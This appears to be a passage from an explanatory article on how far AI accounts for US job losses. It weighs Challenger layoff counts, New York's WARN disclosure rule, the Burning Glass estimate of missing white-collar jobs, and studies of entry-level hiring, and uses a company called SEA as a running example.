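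Challenger's AI count also depends heavily on a few large announcements. It rose from 1,265 in October to 20,992 in November, faster than the spread of AI through workplaces could explain. Much of the increase may come from Procter & Gamble, a consumer goods company based in Cincinnati, which said in November that it would cut 20% to 30% of its product-supply workforce by 2030 and gave AI as one of several reasons. Consumer products companies announced 16,807 cuts that month and employers in Ohio announced 15,790, so Procter & Gamble probably accounts for most of both figures. If Challenger attributed the whole plan to AI, the November count includes up to four years of planned cuts that had several causes.

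Announced cuts are also a small part of all job losses. American employers lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, by the government's count, and November's announcements equal about 4% of that.

Samsung's cuts may be in Challenger's summer totals, but they should not be in the AI category, since Samsung did not cite AI. They would fit better under restructuring or closing a site. Even if Challenger counted all 839 affected roles as job cuts, including those of people offered relocation, they would make up only 0.12% of the year's total.

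### What employers tell the state

Since March 2025, New York's form for WARN notices has included a mandatory question about whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the job losses (Gutstein and Uddin, 2025, *New York Amends WARN Act to Require Disclosure of AI-Related Layoffs*). An employer that ticks the box must then specify AI or another technology, according to TheWrap's *New York Becomes First State to Require Employers Disclose*.

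A little over a year later, more than 160 companies had filed notices and none had attributed its layoffs to AI or automation, the National Law Review reported. In the same period, employers across the country cited AI in tens of thousands of announced job cuts. New York is only one state, and its notices leave out smaller layoffs, but if all the companies answered honestly, the lack of any AI-related layoffs is hard to reconcile with Challenger's figures.

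One explanation is that companies exaggerate AI's role to investors and are more careful on a legal form. Another is that they hide that role from the state. Sarah Rodehorst, whose company sells services to HR departments, told Bloomberg that blaming a layoff on AI carried "real reputational risk", according to Onwards HR's *New York State Updates WARN Notices to Identify Layoffs Tied to AI* (2025). But that risk should also discourage companies from naming AI in public, which many do anyway.

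The question also covers only work that technology has taken over, which is the first meaning. A company that cut staff to pay for data centres, or a phone maker that cut staff because memory chips had become too expensive, could reasonably leave the box empty.

SEA filed its notice in New Jersey, so New York's figures don't include the layoffs. If its office had been in New York, a layoff of this size would have required SEA to answer the state's question. On the available evidence, SEA could truthfully have left the box unchecked.

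Other states are following New York. California's governor signed a law on 30 September 2026 that requires extra disclosure when AI or other automated technology causes a mass layoff, relocation or termination, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Giella (2026) reported in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that three states had such rules by December. California's coverage of relocations is useful for cases like SEA's, because an employer can eliminate jobs during a move and describe all the cuts as part of the move.

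### Jobs that companies never filled

Neither Challenger's count nor a WARN notice shows when a company stops hiring. A November 2026 report from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the non-profit group RAISE US looks for that effect in total employment by extending the 2005 to 2019 growth in white-collar jobs to the present and comparing the result with the actual number. On that trend the United States would have about 33.4 million such jobs, but it has about 31.9 million, a shortfall of 1.5 million, according to *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026).

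White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers attribute the shortfall to reduced hiring, not layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026. That share hardly changed in the wider economy.

The size of the shortfall depends on the assumed trend. The shortfall would disappear if white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly than that trend after 2019 even without AI. The researchers say that higher interest rates and the reversal of pandemic over-hiring may explain part of it. Their subtitle, which the Burning Glass Institute gives as "How AI is narrowing the first rung of office careers", names AI as the cause without that qualification.

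RAISE US has partners in the AI industry, including Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and among large employers such as UPS and General Motors (Boak, 2026, *AI is plowing through the workplace*). The group runs retraining programmes, so it has a reason to stress the problem they are meant to solve. That doesn't make the employment figures wrong, but it is a reason to take the researchers' own doubts about the cause seriously.

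Pave, which collects pay data from more than 8,300 employers, studied more than 120,000 staff at large public technology companies. It found that workers aged 21 to 25 fell from 15.0% of staff in January 2023 to 6.8% in July 2025. Corridor Careers' *AI is disrupting the workforce from the bottom up* presents AI as a key cause of this decline.

A near-freeze on hiring young workers could explain almost the whole drop, because workers leave the age group as they get older. The group spans five years and the study covers two and a half, so about half of the original young workers would have turned 26 by the end. If these companies had dismissed nobody and hired nobody under 26, the share would have fallen to roughly 7.5%. The data don't show whether AI, interest rates or earlier over-hiring caused any such freeze.

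*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, has a stronger design. It uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to compare jobs by how much of the work AI can do, and allows for shocks that hit a whole employer at once. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the most exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to the least exposed after late 2022. There was no such decline among older workers in the same jobs. Because the comparison is largely within companies, a general hiring freeze can't easily explain the result, but companies might have over-hired young programmers in particular and then cut back.

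SEA's cuts would be almost undetectable in all of this research. A job that moves from New Jersey to Texas leaves national employment unchanged, and the few hundred positions SEA may have eliminated are tiny compared with a gap of 1.5 million. SEA also dismissed existing staff, including senior people in sales and marketing, whereas the clearest signs of AI's effect in the data are among young people whom companies didn't hire.

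### Are companies blaming AI for ordinary cuts?

The best evidence for the sceptics is a confidential survey of businesses by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, whose region includes northern New Jersey. In September 2025 the bank reported that about 40% of service firms were using AI, but only 1% had laid anyone off because of it in the previous six months. Because the survey is confidential, companies have little reason to tailor their answers to please investors or avoid bad publicity. However, 13% of the firms expected to make such layoffs in the following six months, and the survey is now more than a year old.

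Data on the wider economy also partly support the sceptics. Employers cut a net 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when forecasters had expected them to add 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4%, according to Associated Press' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). *Frozen job ladder*, by the Canadian bank RBC, found no surge in output per hour like the one that followed the spread of computers and the internet, when growth exceeded 3% a year. It says it is too early to declare a lasting break.

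The timing also suggests that white-collar employment began to fall for ordinary economic reasons rather than because of AI. The decline started in April 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT launched, when few companies were making serious use of the technology and interest rates had just risen steeply.

Later evidence that AI is reducing jobs is harder to dismiss. Core white-collar industries increased their output for three years while shrinking their workforces, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Earlier over-hiring could explain this for a while, but that explanation becomes less convincing the longer the trend continues. The Stanford study and the entry-level adverts both show declines where AI is most useful. RBC, despite its caution, found the sharpest departures from earlier employment trends in finance, insurance and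 information services.

The companies citing AI have also changed. Andy Challenger of Challenger, Gray & Christmas said that those citing it in November included consumer products and insurance companies as well as technology companies, and that they were tying AI to "long-term plans for how the work gets done". An insurer such as Allstate, which named AI as one factor in its cuts, has less reason than a software company to use layoffs to advertise AI. But long-term plans are forecasts, and companies can change them if the software works less well than expected.

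These findings conflict less than the dispute suggests, because employers probably overstate AI's part in the layoffs they announce, while layoff figures omit most of its effect on hiring. AI has also improved so quickly that 2025 surveys and payroll studies may understate its effect on office work by late 2026.
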